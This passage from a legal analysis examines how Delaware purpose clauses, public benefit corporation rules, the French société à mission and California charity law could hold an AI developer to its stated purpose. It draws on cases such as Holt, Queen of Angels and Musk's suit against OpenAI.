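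If a court accepts the argument without qualification, any stockholder could ask for an injunction against any breach of any law, however minor, even if the responsible regulator had decided that the breach did not merit a case. Courts might limit the argument to serious or deliberate illegality, though section 124 makes no such distinction.

For the biology developer, Greenfield's argument doesn't help enforce the limit to biology, because training a general model is not in itself illegal. The argument could matter more at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose purpose clauses rule out few businesses. If a statute forbade them to release a model without a safety test, a stockholder could argue that an untested release was beyond the company's powers. Outsiders often cannot buy shares in a private company, but if Anthropic completes the public share sale it has filed for, anyone who buys its stock could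 try this argument. The buyer would still have to prove that Anthropic was breaking the law.

### What modern courts have done

The first suit to argue that a company's breach of international law was ultra vires concerned the chocolate maker Hershey. In late 2012, a Louisiana public pension fund asked to inspect Hershey's records, alleging that the board had allowed the company to use forced child labour in its cocoa supply. In March 2014, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the case because the fund had given a credible basis to infer wrongdoing.

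Laster's ruling concerned access to documents. He did not hold that the alleged conduct was ultra vires or order Hershey to stop anything. BC Law Magazine, which Greenfield's own law school publishes, nevertheless took the ruling to mean that a court would consider his idea. The fund had spent more than a year on a preliminary dispute over records, and an AI developer could train and release a model in that time.

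Attorneys general have seldom tried to end a company's existence. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Its main recent Delaware example is Backpage, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Open Casebook notes elsewhere that the Court of Chancery acted in that case in 2018 under a similar provision for limited liability companies, a different business form, rather than under section 284. In an older case before Chancellor Seitz, the attorney general accused the Fifth Ward Republican Club of misusing its charter. Neither case involved a lawful business that had strayed into another lawful trade.

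Sulkowski wrote that Delaware's attorney general "shall" revoke a charter for illegal acts. The current text of section 284 is weaker. The attorney general must file a complaint to seek revocation, but the section does not require a complaint for every illegal act, and the court decides whether to revoke the charter.

Sulkowski gives several reasons why stockholders stopped bringing ultra vires suits. Legislators had removed the doctrine's main use, which was to escape contracts. Courts came to recognise managers' duties to stockholders while generally deferring to managers' business decisions, and derivative suits gave stockholders another way to enforce those duties. The spread of broad purpose clauses must also have contributed, since stockholders have few grounds for an ultra vires suit against a company that may do anything lawful. The shortage of cases is therefore weak evidence that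 a court would ignore a strict clause, but it leaves founders unable to predict how a court would apply one to an AI developer.

Noble's decision in the Volgenau case is a modern example of a court applying a restrictive charter provision to a business company, though the provision concerned payments to stockholders, not the company's line of business. SRA International's charter allegedly required that common stockholders receive equal payments per share in a merger. When a private equity firm bought SRA, its founder, Ernst Volgenau, exchanged some of his shares for a stake in the new private company. A Pennsylvania transit authority that owned SRA stock objected that he had received something different from the other stockholders.

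The transit authority had asked for an injunction but dropped the request, and the merger went through. Noble held that section 124 now prevented the authority from challenging the merger's validity, but he allowed its claim that the directors had breached their duties by approving a merger that violated the charter. He ruled only that the claim could proceed and did not find that the directors had done wrong.

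Noble expected the decision to have little effect outside company sales. When directors break the charter in ordinary business, the harm usually falls on the company, so a stockholder would have to sue on the company's behalf. The biology developer's cloud contract is probably such a case. If the founder let the training finish, she could not sue for herself, as SRA's former stockholders did, and would face the problem of proving that the company had lost money.

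A writer on the blog of Widener Law, a Delaware law school, was surprised that Noble applied section 124, having thought it covered only claims that an act was ultra vires. SRA had the power to merge, and its charter regulated only the terms. A lawyer could raise a similar doubt about the biology developer's strong clause, because "the company shall not train" might be an instruction to its managers rather than a limit on its powers. The founders can remove that doubt by adding, "The company has no power to do anything that these rules forbid." A stockholder who sued in time could then rely directly on section 124 for an injunction.

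## What a public benefit corporation must and need not do

The biology developer's founders could avoid the trouble of a strict clause by making their company a PBC, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Delaware law would then require the directors to consider more than the stockholders' financial interests, but it would not require them to keep the company in biology.

### Three interests in no order

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC can name in its charter any benefit that has a positive effect, or reduces a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Medical, scientific and technological effects all qualify. Section 365 requires the board to balance this benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct.

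The code gives these interests no weights and no order of priority. OpenAI's earlier for-profit company had an order. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes its operating agreement, under which the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier that a PBC would by default lose the legal obligation to put the public first. (OpenAI has since accepted a special rule for safety and security decisions.)

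Naming a public benefit doesn't restrict a company's line of business either. The company names the benefit in the same part of the charter as its purpose clause, and can then add "any lawful act or activity". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) mentions publicly traded PBCs including Warby Parker, which sells glasses, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems.

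| Matter | A Delaware PBC must | It need not |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Name a specific public benefit | Limit its lines of business |
| Decisions | Balance the three interests | Put the benefit ahead of profit |
| Reporting | Give stockholders a statement at least every two years | Publish it, or have an outsider check it |
| People affected | Count their interests in the balance | Owe them a duty they can sue on |

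Section 365 protects directors who strike the balance badly. A decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty. A charter can therefore free the director from paying damages for that failure.

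A director's stock in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest when the director balances profit against the public benefit, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders would keep stock worth more than $18 billion at the top of the preliminary price range. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board, and the code lets them weigh profit against the benefit of humanity despite those holdings. The founders have also committed to give away 80% of their wealth.

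### The chatbot under the balancing test

Suppose the biology developer becomes a PBC and names "improving human health through artificial intelligence" as its benefit, but adopts no limit on its activities. Its managers propose a general-purpose chatbot that they expect to earn $400 million a year. The directors read the forecast, ask doctors about the danger of bad medical advice and approve the product, partly because its profits will pay for drug research.

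A stockholder who thinks this betrays the company's purpose would probably lose in court, because the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that plenty of sensible people would make on those facts. But the balancing duty would also have let the directors turn the chatbot down because of the bad medical advice, and a stockholder who sued over the lost $400 million would probably lose too.

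The stockholder would have a better case if the directors had never asked how the chatbot might affect patients, because their decision might then be uninformed. A director who owned the cloud company supplying the chips would not be disinterested. A board might also fail the last part of the test if, for very little profit, it sold a model it knew would help customers make poisons. These requirements constrain how a board decides and, in extreme cases, what it decides, but they do not keep a company out of a market.

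The periodic statement leaves the board similar freedom. Section 366 requires the company to report its objectives, the standards by which it measures progress, facts about its success and an overall assessment. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The biology developer could measure "improving human health" by counting the people who ask its chatbot a medical question, and report success on that basis. Delaware does not require the report to be annual or public, although Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, describes it as both. A company's charter or bylaws can require both, as well as certification by a third party.

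### How much stock it takes to sue

In an ordinary Delaware company, a stockholder can bring a derivative suit with a single share. Open Casebook points out that the drafters of the PBC rules set a higher threshold. Under section 367, stockholders suing to enforce the balancing requirement must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, they must own the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of stock on the day they sue.

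The 2% requirement is hard to meet in a large private company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so plaintiffs would have needed about $17 billion of its stock. Few shareholders own nearly that much. According to Ebrahim, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26% in the 2025 restructuring and Microsoft 27%, so either could have met the requirement alone. An employee with $5 million of stock could not have met it even by joining with a thousand colleagues who each held the same amount.

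Anthropic had the same problem until its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It set a preliminary price range of $70 to $78, at which a plaintiff would have needed between 25,642 and 28,572 shares. The final price was higher, at $83, and the requirement now moves with the market:

| Anthropic share price | Shares worth $2 million |
|---|---|
| $83.00, the offer price | 24,097 |
| $73.85, the low on 25 November | 27,082 |
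| $122.18, the record on 3 December | 16,370 |

CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion on the day of the record, so a 2% stake was worth about $32.6 billion. The $2 million alternative is about 16,000 times smaller. A pension fund or a rich charity could easily buy $2 million of stock. A thousand people could also pool 25 shares each, which would have cost each of them $2,075 at the offer price.

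Plaintiffs would be wise to hold more than the minimum, because news of a safety failure may lower the share price before they sue over it, leaving $2 million of stock worth $1.6 million when they file. Section 367 also keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits, including that the plaintiff must normally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. A campaigner therefore generally can't buy stock after a bad decision in order to sue over it.

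The ownership requirement applies only to suits about the balance. A PBC remains subject to the rest of Delaware's corporation law, so if the biology developer adopts its strong clause as well as the PBC form, a stockholder with one share can still seek an injunction under section 124 against training a forbidden model. The stockholder should claim only that the company exceeded its powers, because if the complaint also cites the balancing duty, the company will argue that the plaintiff must meet the 2% requirement. Founders have less freedom to let more people enforce the balance, because sections 365 and 366 let the charter change some of their terms, but section 367 has no such provision.

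Courts have given little guidance on how strict the balancing duty is. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) lists the lack of case law on directors' duties as one of the form's main drawbacks. No prominent ruling since then appears to have overturned a board's decision for striking the wrong balance. This could mean that boards balance well, but the high ownership requirement for suing and the lenient test would make such rulings rare even if they did not.

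### What studies of benefit corporations have found

Most evidence about public benefit corporations (PBCs) comes from companies much smaller than a frontier AI developer. Dorff and colleagues identified all 295 Delaware PBCs that received investment between 2013 and 2019. These companies had raised over $2.5 billion, an average of about $8.5 million each. Much of the money came from ordinary venture capital firms, which have duties to earn profits for their own investors. These firms invested in PBCs at similar stages to conventional startups, but in slightly smaller amounts.

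Consumer-facing PBCs raised more on average than other PBCs. One explanation is "purpose washing", in which a company adopts the form to impress customers while seeking profit as usual. The investment figures cannot establish this, because they show who funded the companies, not how they behaved. They suggest that investors did not expect the balancing duty to cost them much. Dorff and colleagues concluded that investors treated PBC status as secondary.

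They also expected investment in PBCs to remain mostly in small, new firms for some time. Anthropic is an exception. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reported that investors bought $107 billion of its shares in the offering and an accompanying private sale. Investors might have trusted the board to weigh profit sensibly, or doubted that it would ever give up much of it, and we can't tell which from the price.

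The online textbook chapter *Benefit Corporations* says that early studies found that fewer than 10% of companies produced the benefit reports they owed. Neither Delaware law nor the model law written by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies, expressly penalizes a company for failing to report. Florida, Massachusetts, Minnesota and a few other states have added enforcement measures ranging from fines to loss of benefit status or dissolution.

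That figure is probably a poor guide to whether Anthropic will send its stockholders a statement. A listed company has securities lawyers and thousands of investors who would notice if the statement were missing. The more relevant weakness is that a board can comply fully by measuring itself against an easy standard.

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found 19 PBCs that were or had been publicly traded, not counting shell companies set up to acquire other businesses. Using a dataset of 359 charters, he compared the PBCs' charters with those of ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market. Some PBCs had several provisions that strengthened their commitment, others had none, and most were in between. PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have such provisions.

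Dammann takes the last result as a sign that the form is still developing and that lawmakers should hold back from stricter rules. The sample is only 19 companies, and the link to law firms could also exist because founders who care more about the purpose look for experienced lawyers. An outsider can learn very little from the letters "PBC" about how firmly a company has committed itself, and has to read the charter.

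### Who would want to enforce the purpose?

After Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its mission, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in ProMarket that almost nobody is in a position to enforce an AI company's social purpose. AI developers need huge sums of money, and the investors who supply it want influence, so some companies shield their boards from investors. But a shielded board can also stray from the purpose, and then someone needs the power, information and motive to stop it.

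Tallarita argues that neither donor contracts nor state attorneys general are enough to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. A donor could write a contract that forbids particular transactions, such as selling technology to a for-profit company or giving executives stock options, but no contract can specify who will make a good chief executive in ten years or how to balance safety against income in a case nobody foresaw. State attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board, but he considers them too busy and understaffed to do it well. The purpose therefore depends on the directors' character, which outsiders can hardly judge.

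His argument still holds after Anthropic's listing, though the obstacle to suing has changed. An investor can now gain the right to sue by buying about $2 million of stock. But the typical holder of that much stock bought it to make money, and a successful suit might reduce the company's earnings. A charity could buy shares solely to sue, but it would pay its own lawyers at first and gain little from winning, and the court would apply a test that most board decisions pass. OpenAI's foundation has ample stock and a charitable reason to act. However, because all but one of the directors serve on both boards, as Ebrahim notes, they would have to sue over their own decisions.

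Tallarita wants companies to disclose about as much as listed companies do and to give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the purpose. He concedes that designing such an incentive may be impossible. A charter could conceivably pay a bounty to an outsider who proves that the company broke a safety rule, but the rule would have to be definite enough for someone to prove a breach.

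He goes further than he needs to when he rejects tight contractual limits as a "non-starter" for any serious company in a fast-moving field. The biology developer's strong clause specifies which models the company may train and leaves other decisions to its directors, such as who should be chief executive and how much to spend on safety. His objection has more force for a frontier AI developer, because its whole business is general-purpose models and it has no natural boundary like biology to stay within.

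### Why latitude may be worth having

A duty that is hard to enforce may still give directors a defence. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly to Anthropic. If its board delayed a profitable model for six months because of a safety concern, and stockholders sued over the lost income, the directors could answer that Delaware law required them to consider more than income.

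How much this adds depends on what an ordinary board could already do. Dammann reports the common view that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may protect other people only as far as doing so serves stockholders in the long run. Dorff and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute this. Even on the common view, directors could usually defend a delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had put off its share sale to deal with safety concerns. An ordinary board could have defended the same choice.

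The difference is clearer when a company is for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. He may overstate this, because Delaware law often lets an ordinary board keep its company independent. But once the board decides to sell control for cash, it must normally seek the best price it can reasonably get.

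If the biology developer were an ordinary company with two cash bidders, its board would have trouble turning down $10 billion from a chatbot maker to accept $8 billion from a hospital group that promised to continue its research. If the company were a PBC, the board could choose the hospital group and explain that patients would be better off. This is a substantial advantage for founders who worry about who might own a dangerous technology.

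The protection covers only lawsuits, and stockholders can apply pressure in other ways. They might vote down the $8 billion deal or elect new directors who prefer the chatbot maker. Dammann warns that a PBC may drop its social goals in practice because of investor pressure, or amend its charter to become an ordinary company. Anthropic has tried to limit that pressure with special classes of shares.

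Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, focus on the danger to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up for humanity. Fried and Reiter think the resulting conflict may be unmanageable. Their worry and Tallarita's, though seemingly opposed, both follow from the discretion that the PBC form gives a board. Within the loose limits of sound judgment, a board may give up $2 billion to benefit patients or sacrifice patients' interests to gain the same amount.

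### The French société à mission

France created its own version in 2019. Under its Commercial Code, a company can call itself a société à mission, roughly a "company with a mission", if its articles state a reason for existing and specific social and environmental objectives. As in Delaware, the company can carry on any lawful business. The French form also assigns people to check on the company.

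A mission committee monitors progress towards the company's objectives. It is separate from the company's governing bodies and includes at least one employee. It can demand the documents it needs, and it reports every year to the meeting that approves the accounts. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee. An independent third party periodically verifies whether the company is meeting its objectives, and the company must publish the resulting opinion.

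If the verifier finds that the company has missed an objective, the public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop using the title. This lets people who own no shares take enforcement action, which Delaware law does not allow. But the only penalty is losing the title. Neither the committee nor the verifier can veto a product, and a company can give up the title if it values its new business more.

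The form also doesn't protect managers from investors. The food company Danone became a société à mission in 2020. In March 2021 its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change, after shareholders complained about financial performance. Danone kept its status, so his removal doesn't show that the company abandoned its mission.

The French checks would be most useful to the biology developer as a source of information. Committee members with access to training records might notice a protein model turning into a general one well before stockholders read about it in a report. The founders can reproduce most of these checks in Delaware by requiring annual public statements and outside certification under section 366, and by writing a committee with access to documents into the charter. If the same charter contains the strong clause, the committee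 can alert a stockholder in time to seek an injunction.

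## How charity law ties assets to a purpose

The biology developer's founders could instead organise it as a charity, which is how OpenAI began in 2015. A charity has no stockholders with a claim to its profits. It holds its money, chips and models for the purposes in its charter, its directors must serve those purposes, and the state's attorney general can sue if they don't. A charity that abandons its purpose may have to give up its assets, whereas a business company can change its purpose and keep its assets if its backers have enough votes.

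### Property held for a purpose

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for particular people, such as the children of someone who has died, and those people can sue if the trustee misuses it. A charitable trust serves a purpose, such as treating the sick. Its beneficiaries are usually too many and too loosely defined to sue for themselves, so the attorney general enforces the trust on the public's behalf.

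Many American charities are corporations, which own their property themselves, but courts apply much the same rules to them as to charitable trusts. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal restated the principle that if a corporation exists solely for charity, all its assets are subject to a trust for the purposes in its articles (its charter), even if donors attached no conditions to their gifts. A donor to a biology charity therefore doesn't need a contract to restrict the gift to biology.

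A charity's directors, unlike a PBC's, have no stockholder returns to weigh against the public benefit. The charity can charge customers and pay staff, but it must put any surplus back into its purposes.

### The college that stopped teaching osteopathy

The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths in California since 1914. Osteopaths held the same unlimited medical licence as other doctors, but their training emphasised the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand. In 1961 most of the college's trustees decided to turn it into an ordinary medical school. Under an agreement between the state's medical and osteopathic associations, they would seek approval from the American Medical Association and drop "osteopathic" from the college's name, which became the California College of Medicine. By then it held more than $1.5 million, and it had raised donations by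 presenting itself as an osteopathic college.

Three trustees sued the other 23 to stop the change. They also named the attorney general as a defendant. He replied that his office had reviewed the plan and found no harm to the public interest. He and the majority argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case. The trial judge dismissed the suit without hearing evidence, and the three trustees appealed.

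In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held, in an opinion by Justice Roger Traynor, that a minority of a charity's trustees may sue the majority. Traynor reasoned that the attorney general might never learn of a breach, and might be too busy to act unless the public harm was serious. A fellow trustee is in the best position to notice a breach. Trustees are also few and already responsible for the charity, so letting them sue would not expose it to harassment by strangers. Justice McComb dissented because the statute named only the attorney general.

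Traynor also rejected the attorney general's reason for staying out: "The trust is not fulfilled merely by applying the assets in the public interest." California might have needed ordinary doctors at least as much as osteopaths, but donors had given the college money to train osteopaths.

The majority trustees could reasonably argue that the college's articles covered ordinary medicine, because they allowed it to teach "all branches of learning" connected with health. Traynor read those words together with the ones before them, which described an osteopathic college, and concluded that the college could teach ordinary medicine only as far as this was useful in training osteopaths. Whether the new curriculum would go further was a question of fact for a trial. The court assumed for the appeal that the three trustees' allegations were true, so it never found that the majority had broken the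 trust.

The ruling suggests that an AI charity can break its trust while keeping the same staff, the same equipment and a worthy goal. But its test depends on emphasis, which makes it hard to apply early. If the biology charity trained a general model "to improve protein design", a court following *Holt* would ask whether the model serves the biology work or has begun to replace it. The answer may be unclear until the charity has spent a lot of money. The strong clause from the earlier example avoids that question because it forbids training a general model for any reason.

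### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital was a charity that Franciscan nuns had run in Los Angeles since 1927. By 1970 it was in financial difficulty, and in 1971 its board leased the hospital to a company called W.D.C. Services for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The rent would be at least $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The charity planned to spend much of that money on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles.

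The board also agreed to pay pensions to the nuns' religious order to settle the order's $16 million claim for the sisters' past work. It promised $200 a month for every sister over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. There were 129 sisters over 70, so this came to $309,600 a year. The hospital and the order asked a court to confirm that both arrangements were lawful, and the attorney general opposed them.

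The trial judge approved the lease but not the pensions. The California Court of Appeal ruled against the charity on both. It began with the charity's articles of incorporation, which listed several purposes, including acts of Christian charity and the education of nurses. But its name described a hospital, and the articles didn't mention clinics and provided for spending the hospital's income on improving the hospital or widening its charitable work. The judges concluded that the charity could do many other things as long as it kept operating a hospital.

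The charity's conduct supported that reading. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, told tax authorities that this was its business and asked the public for money on that basis. A charity's fundraising appeals can help establish what its purpose means.

The articles also provided that no listed purpose should limit the others. A similar clause had saved the rubber company's share dealing in *Cotman v Brougham*, but the Californian judges read this one in light of the specific purposes before it, and it did not save the lease.

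The judges said it did not matter that free clinics might have been at least as good a use of the money. The charity had to keep running a hospital or give up its assets. Its articles named who would then receive them: first a hospital in Santa Barbara, then others in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and finally the archbishop of Los Angeles. The judges also rejected the pensions, because the charity had already paid all that the order had asked for the sisters' work and the new claim therefore had no reasonable basis.

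*Queen of Angels* is probably the more useful precedent for AI, because a developer can transfer its work to a company and rely on the resulting income, much as the hospital tried to do. The lessee was in the hospital business, so the building might well have stayed open to patients, but the lease was still a breach because the charity itself would have stopped running a hospital.

Suppose the biology developer is a charity whose articles say that it exists "to operate an institute that trains AI models for biology, and to support education in the life sciences". The two decisions suggest these results:

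| What the charity wants to do | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Train a general model for its own biologists to use | Allowed as far as the model serves the biology work |
| Stop the biology work and offer the public a free medical chatbot | A breach, even if the chatbot would help more people |
| Sell access to its protein models and spend part of the income on teaching | Allowed if the institute keeps running |
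| Lease all its chips and models to a chatbot company and give the rent to schools | A breach, because the institute would close |

### Who can bring a case

The attorney general has the main responsibility for enforcing a charity's purpose, and courts can replace the organization that holds the charitable property as well as order it to stop a misuse. In a case about the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, which reached the Supreme Court of California in 1953, a trial court found that the society had repudiated its charitable trust, and the court appointed a historical society to hold the property. In the California Court of Appeal's *Brown v. Memorial Nat. Home Foundation*, the attorney general had won a judgment removing a nonprofit as trustee. Attorneys general also pursue property that has already left a charity. In the Supreme Court of California's *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a nonprofit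 had dissolved and given its land to its members, and the attorney general sued to place the land under a charitable trust.

Such remedies could let a court move an AI charity's models and chips to another charity with a similar purpose. A business company that breaks its purpose clause risks much less, since an injunction normally leaves its assets under the same management.

It is difficult to get attorneys general to use these powers. *Holt* illustrates Tallarita's concern that their offices are overstretched. The attorney general told the court that he had no information about whether the trustees were diverting assets, yet he had already decided that a lawsuit was unnecessary. A protein model gradually becoming a general one would be much harder for an official to notice than the public change of name and curriculum in that case.

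A director can fill some of this gap by suing, and the other directors can't end the case by voting that director out. At the Lectern's *Ousted nonprofit corporation director can continue lawsuit* (2023) reports that California's highest court ruled this way in *Turner v. Victoria*. The case concerned a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", California's name for a kind of charity, which is unrelated to a Delaware PBC. The ruling protects a director who has already sued. It may not help one who loses the seat before suing, so a worried director has a reason to file early.

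It is harder for anyone other than the attorney general or a trustee to sue. *Holt* accepted that someone with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity may sue, but the court did not have to decide who besides a trustee would qualify. An outsider can ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to bring the case in the state's name. The three trustees in *Holt* sued without this permission, but employees and users of an AI charity would probably need it.

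### How a charity can still drift

The articles of both Californian charities named an institution, a college in one case and a hospital in the other, so the judges could compare what the charity planned to do with what the institution did. Judges could not make that comparison for a purpose such as benefiting humanity. OpenAI's first charter was slightly more specific, but a chatbot, a military system and a chip business could each count as technology "related to artificial intelligence".

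The word "funding" in that charter also distinguishes OpenAI from Queen of Angels, because a charity whose purpose is to fund research can presumably pay others to do it without abandoning that purpose. A critic could fairly answer that OpenAI ran its own laboratory for years and raised money as a nonprofit research group, and that Queen of Angels' own conduct counted against it. But the conduct of Queen of Angels confirmed what its articles already suggested, and it is less clear that conduct alone could narrow a broad clause.

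A for-profit subsidiary creates a different problem. A charity's directors must manage any shares it owns in a company for the charity's purposes, but the company's own assets belong to the company, and its other investors are entitled to a return. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) describe how OpenAI took this route in 2019 because training advanced models cost so much. Investors in its new subsidiary could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. At that limit, a $10 million investment would return $1 billion. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion.

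This arrangement can be lawful if the subsidiary helps the charity achieve its purpose and the charity gets fair value for what it hands over. Both conditions are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI negotiated its October 2025 restructuring with two attorneys general, and its nonprofit kept a minority stake and special governance rights. Murray and Andhov describe the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

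The founders of a biology charity could write into its articles that it must train the models itself and may not transfer them to any company with outside investors. The charity would then have to pay for computing with gifts, grants, loans and customers' fees. OpenAI's founders and their backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, a large sum for a charity but far less than Microsoft later invested. A frontier AI charity will therefore find the subsidiary the hardest weakness to remove, because the subsidiary brings in the money it needs.

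A charity's directors may be able to amend its articles, but an amendment does not necessarily release money the charity has already received. Under California Supreme Court precedent, the charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it accepted them. A court can approve a new purpose under the doctrine of cy pres (roughly, "as near as possible"). Traditionally, the original purpose must have become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the new one must stay close to it.

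Cy pres may be easier to invoke in a fast-moving field. If general models become much better than specialised ones at designing proteins, the biology charity could argue that its original method is now impracticable. A judge might let it use general models for biology, which would still serve the founders' aim. A consumer chatbot would be much harder to justify, unless the founders had described their purpose so loosely that almost any health product was close to it.

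### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes the two claims against them that went to trial. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity's assets and used them to build a commercial company. The second was unjust enrichment, the allegation that they had gained money they should not be allowed to keep. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

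Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to him, and he wanted Altman to leave its board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, put the damages at $150 billion and reported that he also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount he gave.

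The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified, as did two former directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

One of the main questions was whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust. Musk's side said he had given his money, time and reputation to a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

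OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk had himself proposed in early 2018 to take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said OpenAI was still a not-for-profit organisation with a mission. He argued that Musk sued to damage a competitor after founding his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

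Both sides' arguments mix two possible trusts. The first comes from the rule in *Queen of Angels*, under which a charity holds its assets in trust for the purposes in its articles, whatever anyone promised Musk. His interest in a for-profit plan matters little to that trust, since a donor presumably can't give up the public's rights. But its terms would come from OpenAI's broad charter, which left room for commercial work. The second trust would be based on the founders' emails and conversations, and could have stricter terms, such as remaining a nonprofit or publishing the technology. To prove it, Musk would need evidence of a definite commitment, and his own for-profit proposals count against him.

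Brockman's holdings lend some support to the unjust enrichment claim. He revealed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, whereas the California court had struck down pensions of about $300,000 a year for elderly nuns. The comparison is limited because the sisters' order had already received what it asked for their work, and OpenAI could defend Brockman's stake as payment for building the company.

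### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The first question on their verdict form was whether the time limit barred the charitable trust claim. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), an account by Chinese lawyers that cites the court file, jurors who answered yes were not to consider whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had done so.

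The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, these limits put the cut-off dates at August 2021 and August 2022. The International Business Times gives a cut-off date of November 2021 for a third claim, presumably the one against Microsoft.

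OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019, well before any of these dates. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove the cap on investors' profits. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the parties disagreed about the facts.

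Time limits make it especially hard to challenge gradual drift from a charity's purpose. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024 it could say that he should have sued in 2019. Founders of an AI charity could reduce this problem by requiring it to announce each major change and notify the attorney general, which would make clear when the time to object begins. The finding against Musk depended on his knowledge and history, so it does not settle whether someone else's claim would also be late.

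The jury was advisory, so the judge had to make the final decision herself. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor's view that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Appeal judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's decision. She has suggested that Musk will find it hard to overturn, because the timing was a question of fact.

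Musk said at once that he would appeal, but he could not normally do so while other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished. The unfinished parts include his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him and xAI. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal immediately. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI has filed an appeal, but in a different case, about trade secrets. In July the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute.

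Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, another court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. If the parties settle first, a court might never decide that question in this case.

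## OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

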